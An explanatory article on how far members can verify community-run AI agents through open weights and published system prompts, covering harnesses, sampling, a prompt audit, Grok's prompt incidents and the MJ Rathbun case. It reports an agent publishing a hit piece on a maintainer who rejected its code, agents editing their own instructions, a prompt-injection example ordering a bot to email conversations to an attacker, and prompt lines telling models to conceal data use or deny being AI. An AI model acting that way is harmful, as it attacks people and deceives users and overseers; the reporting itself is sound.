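# Open weights and published prompts for community-run AI agents: what users can verify and what they cannot

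## What can the operator of a community's AI agent disclose?

Some online communities run AI agents. An AI agent is software that sends text to a large language model and acts on the output, for example by posting a reply, removing a comment or proposing a change to shared code. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of writing to continue the text it receives. A community-deployed agent acts in a space that people share, such as a chat server, a forum or a code repository, and its actions affect the members. Its operator is the person or group that configures and runs it, and can change it or switch it off.

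Some operators tell members nothing about their agents. Others choose a model that anyone can download and post the instructions they wrote for it. The model and instructions are only two of an agent's parts, so disclosing both doesn't disclose the whole agent.

### Who runs these agents, and whom they affect

PETSc is a library of numerical routines that scientists use to solve large systems of equations. Its developers answer users' questions by email and on the messaging platform Discord, and in May 2025 they faced more than 300 messages across their channels. *AI Assistants to Enhance and Exploit the PETSc Knowledge Base* (Smith, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the bot they built to help. A developer can have the bot draft an answer to a mailing-list question in a private Discord channel, then send the draft, discard it or ask for a revision. Each answer sent this way carries the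 name of the developer who approved it. Users can also message the bot directly, but nobody checks those replies. In mid-2025 the bot was still in private testing. Its operators are also part of the community it serves, since they maintain the software and have to deal with the bot's mistakes.

Moderation bots act on members who never asked them anything. In Reddit's Rules Hub, volunteer moderators write a rule in plain language and a language model enforces it, TNW (2026) reported in August. Android Authority (2026) reported that the trial covered more than 700 communities, whose moderators choose whether the tool flags a suspected violation for review or removes the post. The moderators control the rule, but Reddit supplies the model. A community that wants to control both could run a downloadable model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation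 rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026), this model takes a written policy and returns a labelled decision with an explanation.

In open-source software, the shared space is a code repository, and agents contribute through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents across 116,211 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. Maintainers sometimes start the agent themselves by assigning a reported problem to GitHub's Copilot, which writes a fix and opens the pull request (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026). Copilot and Devin post through bot accounts, but Codex, Cursor and Claude Code post through the account of the developer who launched them (*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 2026). The last three produced about 71% of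 the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's subset of more popular repositories, so a maintainer usually cannot tell from the account name that an agent wrote the code.

The operator can also be a stranger. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) points out that chat communities often rely on bots built by outsiders, and on GitHub anyone can send an agent to anyone's project. Early in 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it, and a long post attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator did not release the file of instructions defining the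 agent's persona until then.

### From a member's message to a reply

Suppose the administrators of an aquarium forum run a helper bot. They have named the bot's model, which anyone can download, and posted its instructions at the top of the help section. They don't own suitable hardware, so they pay an outside company to run the model. Nothing about this setup is unusual. A member writes that two fish have white spots and asks whether a copper medicine is safe to use in a tank that also holds shrimp. The bot should say no, because a dose of copper that cures the fish can kill the shrimp.

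The message goes first to the harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, calls tools, stores memory and posts its output. The input includes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before any user's message, and memory, which consists of notes the harness saved from earlier conversations. The harness may also add retrieved text, such as passages a search has just found in the forum's care guides. The member's question usually comes last.

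Even the system prompt may consist of several files that change over time. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw, an open-source harness, to set up six agents on Discord, and let twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. OpenClaw keeps the persona, operating instructions, tool notes and user profile in separate files and inserts them into the input on every turn. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. A prompt that the operator publishes may therefore be out of date within days, even if the operator hasn't edited it.

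Retrieved text can matter as much as the choice of model. The PETSc bot's search picks eight candidate passages from the project's documentation, and a second program re-ranks them and keeps the best four. Smith and colleagues tested this on 37 questions, with reviewers who did not know which setup had produced which answer. Adding retrieved text to the same model raised scores on 25 questions and lowered them on none. The test was small, covered one narrow subject and was run by the people who built the system, but it shows how much answers can change while the model stays the same.

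Next, software joins the pieces into one text using a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the system prompt ends and the member's message begins. Each model learns its own pattern in training. If the company running the model applies the wrong template, replies can get worse even if the model and the prompt are the ones the operator named.

The markers matter because developers train models to put the system prompt above the user's message when the two conflict, and to put both above text that a tool brings in. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces the example of a chatbot that looks up a basketball score and retrieves a web page containing an order to email the user's conversation to an attacker. A model that follows the ranking gives the score and ignores the order, but models learn the ranking in training and can fail to follow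 it. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model developer's rules come first, the operator's next and the user's last, and in which the people who write one layer may be unable to see the others. With a downloadable model, the developer's layer consists largely of habits from training, so there may be no hidden text to publish.

The text now goes to the model as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The weights are the numbers learned in training that, with the code that runs them, make up the model. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

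$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can change. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. Suppose the reply to the aquarium question could begin only with "No", with a score of 2, or "Yes", with a score of 1. The bot would begin with the wrong word, "Yes", 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, 12% at 0.5, and 38% at 2. Real scores are usually more lopsided, but the temperature still affects the replies, and a member who reads the prompt and knows the model cannot see the temperature setting.

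The model outputs only text, which may be a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that the harness carries out, such as searching the care guides or removing a post. The result goes back into the input, and the model runs again. A filter, often a second, smaller model, can block or replace a reply before anyone sees it. Some turns start without a message. For example, OpenClaw by default runs the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist.

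The served system is everything that produces a reply: weights, number format, prompts, harness, memory, tools, filters, sampling settings and host. Number format matters because a host can store the weights with fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization and can change behaviour. The host is whoever runs the weights, often somebody other than the operator. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes calls to a model on a vendor's machines as the default way to deploy a capable agent, including calls to openly released models on services such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI. In that arrangement the operator controls the prompts and tools but the model runs elsewhere, so a change by the host can affect a community without any action by the operator. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) reports experiments with forum agents running on Anthropic's proprietary Claude models, in which a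 silent change of the served version raised the rate at which an agent declined to engage on one Reddit forum by 25% but made almost no difference in most of the other communities tested.

### Degrees of disclosure

If an operator gives only the model's name, members can look up published test results, but the name must be exact because developers release many sizes and versions under one label. If the model is open-weight, anyone can also download its weights, so a member with the right hardware can run a copy and ask it questions. The developer may still keep the training data and training code private, and usually does. A fully open model, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, includes both, so outsiders can search the training text for the origin of some behaviour or, with enough money, repeat the training. People use "open source" loosely for both open-weight and fully open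 models. The developer decides at release how open a model is, so the operator of a community bot can only choose which model to run.

The operator writes the prompt, however, and can publish as much of it as they like. A summary ("friendly, sticks to fishkeeping") discloses the least, because it leaves out the wording that the model receives. The full text is better, and a versioned text with its history of changes is better still. The examples of versioned prompts come from commercial chatbots. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, but Anthropic publishes Claude's in its release notes and xAI posts those of its chatbot Grok on GitHub, where each edit has a date. Neumann and colleagues, in their study of users' views on system prompts, reproduce edits from July 2025 in which xAI deleted a line about politically incorrect claims on the 9th and added a similar one on the 12th.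 Someone who had only the later text would not know that the line had been removed.

The edit history of an agent's instructions matters more when the agent can rewrite them. MJ Rathbun's file ended by inviting the agent to update the file as it learned who it was. According to The Shamblog, the operator could not say when the line "Don't stand down" was added or changed. Although the full text was public by then, readers could not tell whether a person or the agent had written that line, which seemed to matter most.

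Besides the prompt, an operator can disclose the harness code and the logs. The harness code shows what else enters the input and which tools the agent can use. It can be public even when the model is not: Botender, a tool for designing Discord bots, has public code but uses OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4.1. Logs record the agent's inputs and outputs on particular occasions. The PETSc team, for example, keeps a database with the question, the assembled prompt, the response, the date and the model used. Shambaugh had no such logs for MJ Rathbun, only the agent's visible actions on GitHub, so he could only estimate the probability of each explanation: 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent at all. Logs of a community bot also contain what members wrote to it, which is one reason an operator might publish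 everything except the logs.

A pinned prompt, in the sense useful to members, is a system prompt posted where they can read it and fixed to a stated version until the operator announces a change. Operators often say that they have "pinned" their prompt, but the word has two meanings. Pinning a post on a forum or chat server keeps it at the top of the page, where members will find it. Pinning a piece of software fixes it to an exact version until someone deliberately changes it. An operator may do only one of these. The posted prompt may be six months old and no longer match the live one, or the live prompt may be fixed in a settings file that no member has ever seen.

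The aquarium forum's administrators promise that. Their post names an open-weight model with its version number and gives the full system prompt, marked version 4, with the date of the last change. One line of the prompt requires a warning about shrimp and snails whenever copper comes up. The post does not mention the harness, the memory, the search through the care guides or the temperature. The administrators have never held a copy of the weights, so they cannot vouch for them from their own knowledge. They send text to a host and get text back, and hosts differ in how they run the same model, so the administrators could be honest and still be wrong about what answers their members.

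Suppose the bot tells the member with the spotted fish to go ahead with the copper. Anyone can read the administrators' post and see that they disclosed the line about shrimp. The post doesn't show whether version 4 was in the input that evening or whether the host was running the named model. It also doesn't show how the bot behaves. The bot may ignore the line some of the time even if every word of the post is true, and it may give good advice for months on a model that nobody named.

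## What have readers learned from published system prompts?

Any member of the aquarium forum can read the bot's prompt. If the line about shrimp were missing, a shrimp keeper with no training in machine learning could notice and ask for it before anyone lost a tank. This is the best argument for publishing prompts. Readers can't interpret the billions of numbers in the bot's weights, but they can read in ordinary language what the operator asked the model to do. If the operator also keeps the old versions, members can see when those instructions changed.

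Nobody seems to have tested this argument on community-deployed agents, beyond single cases such as MJ Rathbun. The evidence comes from commercial chatbots and coding tools, which have huge audiences and many critics who search their prompts for embarrassing lines. A forum bot has neither, so a bad line in its prompt could be public for a long time before anyone read it.

### An audit of 88 commercial prompts

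*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial products, including 37 general chatbots, 25 coding assistants and nine autonomous agents. It assessed whether the instructions work for or against the user, using eight dimensions: openness about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, respect for the user's own choices, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness.

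The auditors scored the prompts roughly sentence by sentence. They first set aside any instruction that the product needs in order to function, such as an order to save the user's preferences with a memory tool. They then labeled each remaining instruction on every dimension it affects, with +1 if it protects users and −1 if it works against them. For example, "I am Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic" scores +1 for openness about being an AI, while "NEVER say you are an AI" scores −1. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, proposed the first labels. Six trained annotators then removed the weak ones and could add any that the model had missed, and three experts made the final decision. The count of bad instructions is cautious because a −1 stood only if all three experts agreed. The team thought it worse to accuse a product wrongly than to miss a good instruction.

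Lin and colleagues say they audited 3,249 instructions, but their final dataset has 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages, and they don't reconcile the two figures. Of the labels, 2,346 are protective and only 74 are problematic, but the problematic ones come from 34 products, or 39% of the sample, which the paper rounds to 40%. All but one product had at least one protective instruction, and 21 (24%) had them on all eight dimensions.

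The typical offending prompt is mostly decent, with one or two bad lines. One prompt tells the model to work the user's personal information into its replies and never reveal that it is doing so. Another tells the model to assume that a terminal command succeeded if the expected output doesn't appear. Publishing the prompts lets readers see these instructions, which would be hard to discover by chatting with the product. The first is meant to keep the user from noticing, and the second shows only when something has already gone wrong.

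The most common problems involved the user's own choices and appeared in 18% of products. Many came from coding assistants and autonomous agents whose prompts instruct the model to carry out its plan without asking for confirmation. If a community's agent can delete posts or change shared code, members would want to look for such an instruction first. The experts also set aside 29 passages that they found risky but couldn't call plainly wrong, such as "Never end or suggest ending the conversation."

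Prompts also grew between 2024 and the end of 2025, from an average of about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, or perhaps ten printed pages. The average number of protective instructions rose from 15 to 38. Based on those averages, protective instructions per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to 1.3, so some of the increase may be due to longer prompts. Lin and colleagues interpret the increase as growing attention to users, which may also be right. The share of products with a problematic instruction peaked at 67% in early 2025, dropped to 19% by the third quarter and rose to 29% in the fourth.

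The auditors took all 88 prompts from six public collections on GitHub, not directly from the companies. Volunteers fill these collections with prompts that companies have disclosed or users have leaked. Users often leak a prompt by asking the chatbot to print its instructions. The collections' maintainers told the auditors that they repeat the request in separate sessions and check that the same text comes back. This guards against a model making something up, but not against every error. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, the programmer Simon Willison discusses a text that a user had extracted from Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of xAI's chatbot. Willison could not rule out that the bot had searched the web and returned the published prompt of the ordinary version.

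Lin and colleagues tried to check the texts against each other, but 38 of the 88 products appeared in only one collection. Of the other 50, only 22 had copies that overlapped by more than 70%. The team attributes the lower overlap in the rest to different dates and to collectors who kept or dropped the tool descriptions. That is plausible, but it means two honest collectors can post quite different prompts for the same product. The team also acknowledges that it can't confirm any of these texts was live, and that products with easily extracted prompts may be over-represented. The 40% figure covers only products whose prompts became public, and nobody knows whether the others are better or worse.

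The auditors also did not run the products, so a +1 records only that a prompt contains a protective sentence and doesn't measure how far the model follows it. A model may also behave well without being told to. Only about 60% of the products had a protective line on unsafe requests, which Lin and colleagues call a genuine gap. They may be right, but developers also train models to refuse such requests, and a prompt without the line doesn't show whether that training was enough. The paper's ranking of companies also compares only the text of prompts. Anthropic leads it with an average of 62 protective labels per product and almost no problematic ones. A Claude model made the first selection of passages, though people reviewed every label afterwards. Lin and colleagues would prefer independent auditors to review prompts in confidence rather than have every company publish them.

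### The Grok episodes

Grok is a harder test of how useful published prompts are, because several things went wrong with its instructions while people outside the company were reading them.

In February 2025, several X users noticed a new line in Grok's prompt instructing it to ignore sources that say Donald Trump or Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, spreads misinformation. Users could read the prompt because xAI had deliberately left it unprotected. Its co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out. "The system is working as it should," he added, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He had a point in this case, because users could tell from the wording alone, without running a test, that a chatbot billed as truth-seeking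 should not have such an instruction.

The next failure showed in Grok's replies. Early on 14 May, the bot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Its answers about its own instructions were contradictory. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, CNBC got the reply that nobody had programmed Grok to promote the idea, while other users got the reply that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real. xAI then stated that somebody had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's review process. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub from then on, so that the public could comment on every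 change, and to add checks on employees' edits.

The published prompts had their first serious test within two months, when Grok posted antisemitic messages on X on 8 July 2025, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison read the public prompt and reasonably guessed that the cause was a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on 9 July, which suggests it suspected the same cause.

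A few days later, xAI itself gave a different explanation. In a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said the root cause was "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and that this was independent of the language model. In a further passage, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update was made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and added "deprecated instructions" that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update stayed live for 16 hours.

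News reports differed on whether to blame the code or the prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes an outdated instruction that had slipped into the system prompt. Both versions are compatible with a close reading of xAI's statement, which says that a change in the harness put old text back into the model's input. That text included the sentence "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison searched the history of the published prompts and found that this sentence had never appeared in them. Someone who had studied every version on GitHub would have found a plausible cause, but by xAI's account it was the wrong one. Only xAI could identify the right one, and outsiders cannot check its explanation. The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt change could push a well-trained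 model so far.

The same week, users also noticed that Grok 4, which xAI had just released, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. On 15 July xAI attributed this to the model's reasoning that it had no opinions of its own as an AI and that xAI had made it, which led it to search for what the company or Musk thought. xAI also said that when people asked for the model's surname, which it doesn't have, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" joke. The company added lines to the prompt to prevent both behaviors and pointed readers to the changes on GitHub. One of the new lines calls for independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

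In this episode, the change history worked as its supporters would hope. It recorded the exact wording and date of each correction. It also showed that xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the surname fix, which suggests that the first version hadn't solved the problem. The history could not show the cause, because according to xAI no instruction had told Grok to consult Musk.

Critics have since cited Grok's public prompt in the dispute over sexualised images that the bot generated. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk Is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* pointed to line 13, which states that the words "teenage" and "girl" in an image request do not necessarily imply a minor. The line shows that xAI had considered how Grok should treat those words and had chosen the looser reading, so the company could hardly call the matter an oversight. It doesn't prove that the instruction led to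 any particular image.

xAI's prompt repository no longer seems to be current. In July 2025, Willison had already complained that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and urged the company to make each live change appear there automatically. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had updated three other repositories that month but had last updated the prompt repository on 18 November 2025. xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) lists announcements that Grok 4.6 had arrived on several cloud services in August and that Grok Bot had gained a closer connection to X on 1 September. It is much more likely that xAI changed the live prompts without updating the public copy than that ten months of new models and features required no new instructions. The repository carries no notice about whether its prompts are current, so a newcomer could easily mistake the old text for the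 present one.

### Anthropic's archive and Zed's source code

Few large developers publish their prompts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, keeps an indicator of companies' prompt transparency. In the winter 2025 edition, only Anthropic and xAI published theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclosed nothing for their leading systems. (The indicator dates the first Grok incident to February 2024, a year too early.) By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. He doesn't say why he left out xAI, but its repository had gone five months without an update by then.

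Anthropic released one prompt with Claude 3 in March 2024 and has published prompts regularly since that August, with a commitment to log its changes. The archive is a single long page, which makes versions hard to compare. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, split it into separate files with a dated entry for each revision, using the version-control software that programmers use for code. A reader can now look up when a given sentence first appeared. For example, the prompt for Opus 4.5 includes a sentence that Claude need not apologise to people who are unnecessarily rude to it, and Anthropic added the same sentence to the prompts of two existing models on 19 November 2025. A reader learns from this that Anthropic wanted the change across its range and did not wait for new models to make it.

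Anthropic's archive of system prompts covers Claude's website and mobile apps but not the API, the service through which other people's software sends text to the model. A Discord bot built on Claude runs on whatever prompt its operator wrote, so the server's members would learn nothing about that prompt from the archive.

The second gap is that the published prompts leave out the descriptions of the model's tools, as the Future of Life Institute noted in its summer 2025 edition, citing Willison. The model receives these descriptions too, and they can contain many instructions. When Anthropic let the small apps that users build inside Claude send their own requests to the model, the details of how this worked were in the tool descriptions. *46 posts tagged “system-prompts”* describes how Willison had to get the chatbot to reveal them. Lin and colleagues' copy of the prompt for Claude Opus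 4.6 has about 102,000 characters, and another collector's copy, which includes the full tool definitions, has 237,000. Neither is Anthropic's official text, but if the longer copy is accurate, more than half of the text the model receives before the user's first message could be the kind of material the archive omits.

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, publishes its prompt as a file in its public program code rather than in an archive. The company also displays the whole text, including the rules for using tools, on a page it jokingly titled *Leaked Prompts*. The text is a template with slots for the date, the name of the model and the user's own standing instructions. Some parts are conditional, such as the section on delegating work to other agents, which appears only if that feature is available. Prompts can therefore differ between users, but each user can work out their own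 from the template and the code.

Having the code also helps readers distinguish requests to the model from restrictions enforced by software. Zed's prompt tells the agent not to commit changes (record them in the project's history) unless the user explicitly asks, but a model might disregard that. When the sandbox is on, the prompt also says that terminal commands cannot write to the directories where this history is stored unless the user approves. The software is supposed to enforce this second rule, and a programmer can read the code to see whether it does. Readers of Anthropic's archive can't make this check. A community operator could take either approach, though Zed's is arguably easier for a small team because nobody has to remember to update a second copy. It still doesn't show whether the copy running on the operator's server matches the public one.

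### What a reader can establish from text alone

A published prompt may be incomplete even if its author has withheld nothing. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, without supplying a system prompt, and it answered correctly. OpenAI was evidently adding text. When he supplied a system prompt that asked for French, the model gave the date in French, so the hidden text was still there alongside his. xAI's repository also contains passages that the company inserts before API customers' prompts. An operator who builds a bot on such a service can publish every word they wrote and still not know everything the model receives. With an open-weight model, whoever hosts it decides whether to add text. For the aquarium forum, that is the company whose machines the administrators rent.

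Some of what an agent does never passes through the prompt. Grok Build is xAI's coding agent, and in July 2026 a security researcher known as Cereblab recorded the data it sent over the network. The iXBT.com article *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026) describes the results. With a 12-gigabyte test project, the tool sent about 192 kilobytes in its request to the model but uploaded 5.1 gigabytes to xAI's cloud storage. It uploaded a project even when the researcher asked it only to reply "OK", and switching off the "Improve the model" setting made no difference. xAI stopped the uploads hours after the report came out by changing a setting on its servers, so users didn't have to install anything. The researcher found all this by measuring traffic, and reading the agent's instructions would not have revealed it.

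xAI responded by publishing Grok Build's source code, about 844,000 lines of it. The Developpez.com article *xAI a publié le code source de l'agent de codage IA* notes that the disabled upload code is still in there, and that the company released everything as a single entry with no history. Readers can therefore confirm that the feature existed. They can't look up when xAI added it or how it changed.

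Even a full prompt history is only as reliable as the person who keeps it. Willison's timeline of Claude's prompts is useful and honest, but its dates are artificial because he had the software stamp each entry with the date from Anthropic's page. Anyone can do this, so an operator could rewrite a prompt's history to remove an embarrassing week. Members can easily check for such changes if they save a copy of each version as it appears and compare it with the published history.

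Suppose a member of the aquarium forum has done this. She can read the exact instructions the administrators say they gave the bot and judge whether they should have given them. She can see that the shrimp warning was added in version 4, and roughly when. If the prompt contained an instruction to recommend a sponsor's medicine, she could object that same day, without waiting to catch the bot doing it. If there is no such instruction, she still can't conclude that the bot has no such habit, because the habit could come from the model's training or from text that somebody else adds. If the bot does start to push one brand of copper treatment, the prompt is a reasonable place to look first, but a line that seems to explain the behaviour may have had nothing to do with it, as readers of Grok's prompt found in July 2025.

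## How far does the prompt determine what the agent does?

The prompt is text at the start of the model's input, and it changes the scores of the tokens that could come next. The model doesn't execute it the way a computer executes a program, so a member who has read the shrimp line in the aquarium bot's prompt can't be sure of a warning every time copper comes up.

In the earlier example, "No" had a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of 1, and the bot wrongly began with "Yes" 27% of the time at a temperature of 1. Suppose those scores belong to a prompt without the shrimp line, and that adding the line raises the score of "No" to 5. The chance of the wrong word is then

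$$\frac{1}{1+e^{5-1}} \approx 1.8\%$$

In this example, one sentence in the prompt removes more than nine tenths of the errors, and nothing in the software catches the rest. The figure is invented. A reader can't tell from a real prompt how large the effect will be, because that depends on how the developer trained the model and on everything else in the input.

### Why one prompt can produce different behaviour

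Training largely decides how strongly a model responds to instructions. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues cite several studies in which models acted more reliably on values from their training, such as helpfulness, than on values stated in a prompt. Changing the model can therefore change a bot's behavior even if the prompt stays the same. A community also cannot assume that its experience of an upgrade will match another community's, since the silent version change in the forum experiments described earlier had very uneven effects.

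Prompts can also contradict themselves. If the aquarium prompt asks for replies under forty words and also for a full warning, the model may not be able to do both. Developers train models to rank the operator above the user, but that ranking doesn't resolve a conflict between two of the operator's own instructions. Even where the ranking applies, Neumann and colleagues found reports that models resolve conflicts with only moderate accuracy and sometimes follow the lower-ranked instruction more reliably than the higher-ranked one.

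Small changes to a prompt, such as replacing "should" with "must" or reordering the instructions, can change how a model responds. This makes a prompt's edit history harder to interpret, because an edit that seems cosmetic may change the bot's behaviour and a substantial new paragraph may have no effect.

The length of the conversation is another cause. A member might mention her shrimp, discuss filters for forty messages, and only then ask about copper. Studies in the review describe models "forgetting" instructions in long inputs and becoming less consistent over many turns. Some developers reinsert the prompt at intervals to counteract this. The harness determines whether a bot does this, so members can't tell from the prompt.

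The rest of the input can also conflict with the prompt. Retrieved documentation improved the PETSc bot's answers, but retrieved text can make answers worse. If the search finds a care guide that recommends copper for white spot and never mentions shrimp, the bot receives text that supports the wrong answer.

Agents also build up memory as they run, and some write a great deal of it. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) reports that three agents running on Discord for 22 days in February made 707 edits to text files, none of which would appear in a prompt posted on the first day. Of these edits, 71 were to MEMORY.md, the file that carries notes from one session to the next, which is about one per agent per day.

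Tools add text to the agent's input and change what an instruction leads to. An instruction to be blunt produces blunt replies in a chatbot that can only reply, but it can also lead an agent with web publishing tools to publish a blunt page about someone.

Random sampling adds variation even when the input is identical. An operator can reduce it by lowering the temperature, but that helps only if the right token already has the highest score. If "Yes" scored 2 and "No" scored 1 in the example instead, the bot would begin with "Yes", the wrong word, 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At a temperature close to zero, it would give the same wrong answer almost every time.

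An operator can't look up how large these effects will be for a particular bot. Neumann and colleagues cite work in which a prompt's effect varied with the model, the subject and small changes in phrasing, so a compliance rate measured on one model is weak evidence about another.

### What 287 papers claim about control

*Prompt Governance?* appeared in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Neumann and colleagues searched a large academic database for papers from 2022 to 2025 on "system-level instructions", their term for system prompts and other instructions that persist or outrank the user's. The search returned 923 records. They screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full and kept 287. From these they extracted each distinct claim about what such instructions are for or what they achieve, and marked whether it supported or cast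 doubt on the instructions' ability to serve that purpose.

They sorted the claims into eight goals. Six concern the behaviour of the system:

- alignment, or acting on the values of the people involved
- accessibility, or letting people without technical training steer the model
- adaptability to a subject, role or persona
- performance on tasks
- stability, or consistent behaviour
- security against attack

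The other two concern the prompt itself. Implementation covers how to write and maintain it, and auditability covers whether anyone can inspect it and trace its changes.

Papers disagree about how far the prompt determines what an agent does. A paper on one assistant describes its behaviour as "governed entirely by the system prompt", while another concludes that users "are essentially operating blind". Many papers treat giving the model a persona as a core use of prompts, but one found that the effect "might largely be random". Researchers also disagree on whether long, specific prompts work better than short ones.

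Much of this research supports the use of prompts. In some studies, stating values explicitly made unsafe outputs less frequent, and stating priorities helped models resolve conflicts between values. Others used prompts to enforce moderation policies for particular audiences, or to block a significant share of malicious inputs. Some effects persisted across subjects and over longer interactions. Simpler requests can work very well. In the test described earlier, a short system prompt made GPT-5 answer in French. Community administrators can reasonably expect a prompt to determine their bot's language and tone, and most of what it talks about.

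Some of the contradictions may come from counting different things. One study may report fewer unsafe outputs on average over many replies while another reports exceptions that violate explicit instructions, and both could be right about the same bot. The papers also cover four years of rapid change, so a weakness found in a 2023 model may have disappeared from the models that communities run now. No paper in the review is recent enough to have tested the models of 2026. Neumann and colleagues classified claims rather than combining measurements, so their review of 287 papers doesn't provide a figure for how often models follow instructions.

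They mainly warn of a "false sense of control". They argue that policymakers who regulate prompts assume readers can infer the author's intent from the text and predict the model's behaviour from it, and that neither assumption reliably holds. The point about intent seems too strong for the plainest cases, since X users could see the purpose of the line in Grok's prompt about Musk and misinformation just by reading it. The point about behaviour is harder to dispute, and it also applies to a forum whose members have read a good prompt and stopped checking the replies.

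### A rule that holds in 99% of replies

Say the aquarium bot follows the shrimp rule in 99% of the replies where it applies, and that it gives 300 such replies in a year. The expected number of breaches is 300 × 0.01, or three. If the replies are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely, the chance of at least one breach is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

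The administrators probably wouldn't discover this by testing the bot. If they ask it 20 questions before launch, they have an 82% chance of seeing no breach. To have a 95% chance of getting through all 300 replies without a breach, they would need a bot that breaks the rule less than once in about 5,800 replies.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because many of the causes above affect several replies at once. Suppose the 300 replies come from 30 conversations of ten replies each, and that in each conversation the bot has a 1% chance of breaking the rule in every reply and otherwise keeps it throughout. The expected number of breaches in a year is still three, but the chance of at least one falls to 26%. A member who runs into the problem gets ten bad replies in a row.

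Failures can also cluster around a type of question. For example, three of the 300 members might give the medicine's brand name and never write "copper", and the bot might miss the connection each time. It would still comply 99% of the time overall, but never for those three members, and repeating the original question would not expose the fault. A bot with a 1% breach rate would get through 300 independent replies without a breach only about 5% of the time, so a clean run of that kind would be good evidence of compliance. If the 300 replies all answer the same question, a clean run is good evidence only about that question.

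If three breaches a year are too many, the administrators can move the rule from the prompt to the harness, which could add a fixed warning to every reply that contains the word "copper". This would be clumsy and would still miss replies that use only the brand names, but it wouldn't depend on the model following an instruction.

### The MJ Rathbun case

The aquarium prompt contains a clear rule, so anyone can tell when the bot has broken it. The instructions for MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer in February 2026, were mostly about character, and readers still disagree about whether the agent broke them or followed them.

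Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month. They received so much poor AI-generated code that they began requiring every contribution to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it. The agent MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request for a small speed improvement proposed in an issue labeled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh explains in The Shamblog that he had spent longer describing and benchmarking the improvement than it would have taken to make it, because he wanted newcomers to have something to learn on. He routinely closed the agent's request. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

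The agent replied on GitHub, "Judge the code, not the coder", and linked to a post on its blog, as Willison (2026) recorded the next day. The post, about 1,100 words long, was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, and claimed that he felt threatened and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It later posted an apology and continued sending code to other projects.

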